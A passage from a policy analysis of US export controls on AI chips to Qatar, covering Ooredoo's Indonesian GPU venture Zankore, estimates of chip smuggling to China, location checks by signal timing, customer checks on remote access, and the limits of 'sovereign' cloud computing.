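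Choosing MEEZA once does not exclude Ooredoo. If Qai takes close to 100,000 chips, it will need far more space than either company had in 2026. Ooredoo could host some of the chips, or rent computing power from Qai and resell it to its existing business customers. If it resold Qai's computing power, it wouldn't need to import any GPUs, but it would depend on Qai's prices, and the customer checks in the agreement might restrict reselling.

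### Did export rules push Ooredoo towards Indonesia?

Ooredoo's biggest announced AI investment is in Indonesia, not Qatar. On 6 August 2026 it unveiled Zankore, an Indonesian company that will rent out GPUs. Ooredoo is taking a 49 percent stake and investing $800 million over five years. According to *Ooredoo leads $800m bet on Indonesia's first AI cloud* (Dina, 2026), Ooredoo's Indonesian affiliate, Indosat, will run the local business, Nvidia will supply GPUs and software, and Nokia will supply the networking. Zankore plans to have its first 200 megawatts in the first half of 2027 and contracts for a gigawatt within three years.

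Assuming each GPU needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including servers and cooling, 200 megawatts is enough for 100,000 to 130,000 GPUs. Zankore's first stage would therefore be about as large as Qai's entire allocation.

Ooredoo may have chosen Indonesia because it could get chips there. In August 2026 Nvidia could generally ship GPUs to Jakarta without a BIS licence, even though Ooredoo is headquartered in Doha. Shipping the same GPUs to Doha required a licence, which might have taken months to get. Avoiding that delay is a real advantage for a project with customers booked for early 2027.

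Fakhroo gave Hancock other reasons. He said Indonesia was vast, with a young population, plenty of land and affordable power from gas and hydroelectric plants. He also expected customers from Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where electricity is getting scarce. Demand for the first 200 megawatts already exceeded supply, he said, and Zankore was "cherry-picking" its tenants. He listed "very forward-looking regulation" among Indonesia's attractions but did not mention US export controls. His silence is weak evidence about his reasons, because a chief executive who depends on Nvidia and American licences has little to gain by complaining about them in public.

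The business itself is better evidence. Indosat became Nvidia's first cloud partner in Indonesia about two years before Zankore, and its GPU cloud earned $33 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. It had at least $1.2 billion in contracted future revenue and expected to have about 28 megawatts of GPU capacity by the third quarter. Ooredoo was expanding something that already had paying customers. (Zankore's own forecasts deserve more caution. They include $9 billion in operating profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation over five years, of which Ooredoo's share is supposedly about $600 million. That is far less than 49 percent of $9 billion, so it may be a figure for a single year.)

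Ooredoo was probably drawn to Indonesia by the size of the market and helped by the absence of a licence requirement, which made it easier to promise the project on a schedule. If avoiding licences had been the main aim, it could also have chosen Algeria or Tunisia, which are closer to Qatar and were also free of the country-based requirement. Ooredoo already had networks in both countries but has not announced anything on this scale in either. It also stayed in the Gulf, where Syntys kept building.

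That second advantage lasted 15 weeks. In its rule of 19 November 2026, BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the places where advanced chips need a licence, because it considered the risk of diversion too high there. Buyers with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the seller meets reporting requirements, but a Jakarta company with a Qatari lead investor seems unlikely to qualify. Some shipments already on their way are exempt for 30 days. Most of Zankore's first GPUs will probably need licences.

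The limits on remote access could also affect it. Zankore has not identified its customers, but the Chinese companies ByteDance and Alibaba are expanding in Jakarta's data centre market. Zankore plans to spread its first 200 megawatts across several providers' buildings. If it served large Chinese customers from a linked network of sites, it could pass the threshold of 12 million TPP with less than one percent of its GPUs.

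Indonesia's communications minister, Meutya Hafid, said on 27 November that the government had prepared three measures in response to the controls, according to Antara News' *Indonesia prepares 3 measures to address US AI chip export controls* (2026). Four days later, Antara News' *US ready to build secure AI export framework with Indonesia* (2026) reported that Washington was ready to cooperate on secure exports. An agreement like Qatar's might solve Zankore's problem, especially if it reserved chips for local companies. But Qatar's chip agreement came 18 months after its economic deal with President Trump in May 2025, and Zankore's first customers expect their GPUs by the middle of 2027.

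## Does limiting chip exports to the Gulf help govern AI?

Limiting chip exports to the Gulf probably helps keep chips out of China, although the smugglers caught so far have mostly used other routes. It does less to control who uses the chips over the internet. Whether the limits are worthwhile also depends on whether buyers such as Qatar could turn to Huawei instead.

### Why governments control chips

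Compute governance means controlling computing power to influence who develops AI and under what conditions. Chips suit this purpose because officials can count them and stop them at a border, which is much harder with software or expertise. Training the most advanced models takes many thousands of chips, and a few companies, mostly American, design the best ones. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that export controls are among the few tools that can prevent a dangerous build-up of computing power. It proposes that an international body set the controls, whereas the US government alone decides what Nvidia may sell to Qatar.

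The United States has used its chip export rules to keep chips from China, to keep the training of the most advanced models in allied countries, to protect model weights, and to win security commitments from buyers. These aims can conflict. Refusing to sell Qatar any chips would keep those chips from China, but Qatar would then have no reason to accept American inspections. Keeping frontier training in allied countries requires limiting the number of chips sold even to a buyer that follows every rule. Protecting weights depends more on security inside the data centre than on the number of chips, because a thief can copy weights without moving any hardware.

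According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), export controls also depend on the ability to check how buyers use chips after the sale, detect diversion through third countries and stop banned companies from renting similar computing power. The controls themselves do not provide any of these abilities.

### The dispute over caps

Harithas criticised the AI Diffusion Rule but explained its logic well. The United States can't police every data centre, so the rule would have reduced the number of spare chips and steered large orders towards companies that accepted strict security standards. A cap also limits the damage if BIS misjudges a buyer, because the buyer has fewer chips to pass on.

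Nvidia and the Trump administration argue that caps drive buyers to Chinese suppliers. If Qatar built its AI industry on Huawei's chips, Washington would lose the revenue and its say over security. BIS (2026) stressed its commitment to "promoting the global adoption of American technology" even when it tightened the rules on remote access in November 2026. Some supporters of stricter controls also take this risk seriously. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests a presumption of denial for countries that are not close US allies, which could make a future AI treaty easier to verify. It warns that this might weaken American influence and speed up China's chip production, but it doesn't estimate by how much.

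Others object to depending on American permission at all. Harithas expected middle-tier countries to resent a rule meant to keep them a generation behind the frontier, because it would forbid them to try to win rather than just tell them they probably won't. Some might build their own AI systems around open models, many of them Chinese. Defenders of the caps can reply that offending these countries is worth it if extremely powerful AI is only a few years away, and Harithas acknowledged that Washington might see it that way.

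Many members of Congress would let exports continue if someone could verify that the chips stayed where they were supposed to be. How much this verification matters depends on how many chips go missing.

### How much smuggling is there, and is any of it in Qatar?

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed public estimate of the computing power smuggled into China. It puts the total through the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

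Epoch AI, a research organisation, reached this figure by combining two methods. For the first, it added up the cases in indictments and news investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling, assuming that about a quarter of diversion is detected, which gave a median of 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by their likely sales, which gave 700,000. The agreement between the two estimates is encouraging, but both depend heavily on guesses about what investigators and reporters missed.

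Two cases make up nearly 90 percent of the alleged total. In one, US prosecutors accuse people linked to Supermicro, an American server maker, of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company, but the indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth in China. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, of which Nvidia found about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 could be in China, but Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) listed no public charges as of 1 December. Nvidia's co-founder, Jensen Huang, has since acknowledged to Congress that some Nvidia chips ended up in China. According to Gioino's *Troubling and potentially telling* (2026), his defence is that Nvidia didn't know.

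None of Epoch AI's cases involves Qatar. The other evidence also points mainly to Southeast Asia:

- C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, traced 50 diverted shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. They were worth only $13.4 million, but the group considers its count far from complete.
- Faisal (2026), in *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China*, describes front companies whose shipments brokers in Southeast Asia redirected to China.
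- *5G CATS* (2026) cites the arrest in October 2026 of a Californian server seller. Prosecutors allege that more than $300 million worth of servers went to China through Malaysia and Singapore.

This is only modest reassurance about Qatar, because until recently the country had few advanced chips to divert and smugglers had easier options. The 2023 rule did not require a licence for exports to Malaysia or Singapore. BIS closed that gap in November 2026, which could make the Gulf more attractive to smugglers.

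Much more computing power could also be diverted from Qatar now. Diverting every chip allowed under the old cap would have added less than 8 percent to Epoch AI's central estimate of the computing power smuggled to China through 2025. The new agreement allows 300,000 chips. If they were all B200s, they would equal about 680,000 H100s, slightly more than that entire estimate.

### Checking where the chips are

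BIS could send inspectors to Doha, but visits are expensive and people can fool the inspectors. According to the Supermicro indictment, the defendants had shipped the real servers to China, so they set up non-working replicas with copied labels and serial-number stickers for inspectors to find (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*).

A cheaper method is to measure how long a chip takes to answer a message from a trusted server. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, so another chip can't easily answer for it. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a chip answers a server in Doha within 5 milliseconds, its greatest possible distance by fibre is:

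5 × 200 ÷ 2 = 500 kilometres

The division by two accounts for the return trip. A chip in Shenzhen, about 6,300 kilometres away, would take at least 63 milliseconds to answer. A slow answer is much weaker evidence, because network congestion could also cause it.

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which is trivial next to a chip deal worth tens of billions. But the method can't track chips in transit or in a warehouse, and a smuggler who took over one of the trusted servers could fake the timings. Developers have built a basic version for the H100, and Nvidia is working on its own, reportedly starting with its Blackwell chips.

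The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill, would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed it and called tracking "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could track chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

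In November 2026 negotiators were considering whether to include the bill in the annual defence act, whose final text was due in December. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that the committee's version might not lead to signal timing, because the Commerce Department could choose "periodic" audits instead, which might give a dishonest owner time to prepare. The department would also have up to a year to impose the requirement, by which time Qatar could have received many of its chips. BIS could make location checks a condition of Qatar's licences without waiting for Congress, but the published terms of the November agreement don't include them.

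### Do customer checks stop remote access?

Location checks only verify where a chip is, so they do not stop a Chinese company from renting chips legally placed in another country. In March 2025, engineers from a Chinese AI company flew to Malaysia with 80 terabytes of data in their suitcases, trained models on rented Nvidia servers there and took the results home, according to Fudzilla's *China dodges US chip bans with Malaysian data laundering* (2025). Epoch AI leaves such rentals out of its smuggling estimate because US rules generally allowed them at the time.

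The November 2026 rule restricts large rentals to Chinese companies, but it depends on sellers and data centres knowing who their customers are. Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that they must investigate indirect as well as direct ownership. A data centre can search company filings for a hidden Chinese parent before it signs a contract. Avellar and Grunewald consider such checks moderately effective, but the checks can't show what a customer does after signing.

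Chips are not necessarily secure with a company based in the United States, either. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports that a CBS News investigation found Chinese-owned companies in the United States leasing or selling advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia. Two thirds of Qatar's new allocation is for data centres that US companies operate, so Commerce would need to check who owns those companies. This should be easy for a large, listed cloud provider and harder for a new one.

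The rule's threshold does limit the damage. It equals about 760 H100s, which would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations at 40 percent of their peak speed. Chinese customers who stayed below it in one data centre could not train a frontier model there, but they could run existing models or train smaller ones. They could also rent from several unconnected data centres. To catch this, auditors could compare the computing power each customer rents with the size of its business. Avellar and Grunewald list such audits as a new idea that nobody yet uses to enforce export controls.

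### Could Huawei supply the Gulf?

Huawei probably can't yet supply the Gulf on the scale of Qatar's agreement with the United States. In early 2025 Harithas judged that the company was at least one or two generations behind Nvidia in performance and manufacturing. But China is expanding production quickly. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, has forecast that SMIC, which makes chips for Huawei, will have capacity for 80,000 advanced wafers a month in 2027, up from 45,000 at the end of 2025. Not all of those wafers will become AI chips, though, and AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which the United States restricts too.

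The smuggling of Nvidia chips into China is evidence of a shortage there. Smuggled chips can cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, and by Epoch AI's central estimate they provided about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025. Chinese companies would have had much less reason to buy them if Huawei could have met their needs. To fill a large Gulf order, Huawei would have to divert chips from customers at home. Beijing might accept that for a prestigious project that needs a few thousand chips, but giving up 100,000 would be a much greater sacrifice.

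When chips for Doha required licences, Ooredoo made its largest AI investment in Indonesia, with Nvidia's chips, and didn't turn to Huawei. Ooredoo is only one company and was already Nvidia's partner, so other Gulf buyers might choose differently. But the argument that export caps would push Gulf buyers to Huawei looks weak for 2025 and 2026. It will become stronger if China can produce more chips than it needs.

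### Leverage after delivery

The United States loses some leverage each time Qatar receives chips, because withholding replacements would have little effect. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45 percent a year. At that rate, Qai would have to replace only 450 of 100,000 chips a year.

Controlling access to newer chips gives the United States more leverage, because a Qatari company that wants to compete internationally will need more American licences as hardware improves. Harithas cites an estimate that the performance of AI hardware doubles every 1.9 years, so a new chip at the end of 2028 would be about twice as fast as one bought at the start of 2027.

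The November 2026 rule also gives the United States legal control over chips already exported. According to Morrison Foerster, the licence requirement can apply if a data centre later starts renting too much computing power to Chinese companies, even if its current owner had no part in the original export. Data centres that already exceed the limit and fail to get a licence may "face future export restrictions".

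But Washington also has something to lose. The U.S. Department of Commerce links the chip agreement to an economic partnership with Qatar that it values at $1.2 trillion or more. Qatar may reasonably doubt that Washington would jeopardise that partnership over a few hundred missing GPUs, which makes the threat less useful against small violations.

### Caps or agreements between governments?

Anyone could read the cap for Qatar and calculate how many chips of a given type it allowed. The new agreement's published terms are vaguer, and a company such as Ooredoo, which has no allocation, can't use them to predict whether BIS will approve its next order.

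In practice the caps weren't very predictable either, since a new administration abandoned them before companies had to comply. Qatar's agreement runs through 2028, almost to the end of President Trump's term in January 2029. That lets Qai plan about two years ahead, if both governments honor it.

Agreements are easier to enforce. A few large data centres run by known companies are easier to inspect than many small buyers, and these companies risk losing future chips if they cheat. By contrast, the AI Diffusion Rule's low-volume exception relied on buyers to report their own purchases truthfully. But the public and most of Congress haven't seen the conditions Qatar must meet, so they have to trust BIS to judge whether it is meeting them.

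Enforcing export limits is a lot to ask of BIS at the moment. Avellar and Grunewald describe the agency as short of money and reliant on outdated technology. In CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026), a source alleges that smuggling cases "died inside Commerce". The department has said it handled the Megaspeed case "strictly by the book". BIS does punish some offenders. Fortune (2026) counted nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over 12 months for semiconductor smuggling to China, but $252 million of that came from one case about chipmaking equipment, not GPUs.

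### How sovereign is Ooredoo's cloud?

In the narrow sense, "sovereign" computing means that data stays inside the country, under local law, on machines run by a local operator. Ooredoo's AI cloud in Qatar can offer this. A Qatari ministry could run an open model there without sending its files abroad, and the GPUs would keep working even if the US government refused to license any more.

In a broader sense, sovereignty means being able to expand and choose customers without another government's permission. Ooredoo doesn't have this freedom. It needs American approval for more advanced chips, couldn't freely resell them abroad, and could lose future supplies if it rents too many of them to Chinese companies. Ending the AI Diffusion Rule did not remove this dependence, because the laws behind it remain in force, as *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) notes.

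Local chips also don't guarantee access to the best models. *Sovereign by necessity?* describes a letter in which the US government required Anthropic, an American AI company, to get a licence before providing its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person. Anthropic withdrew its two most advanced models on 12 June 2026 and restored them on 1 July, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026). A customer in Doha who relied on them would have lost access for almost three weeks, however many GPUs Ooredoo had.

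Qatar has chosen to manage this dependence by moving closer to Washington. On 15 November 2026 it joined the United States and other partners in a declaration on protecting AI supply chains (Al-Monitor, *Middle East allies sign US AI pact*, 2026). The chip agreement followed eight days later. Buying from Huawei would not have made Ooredoo's cloud fully sovereign either, because Beijing could set its own conditions.
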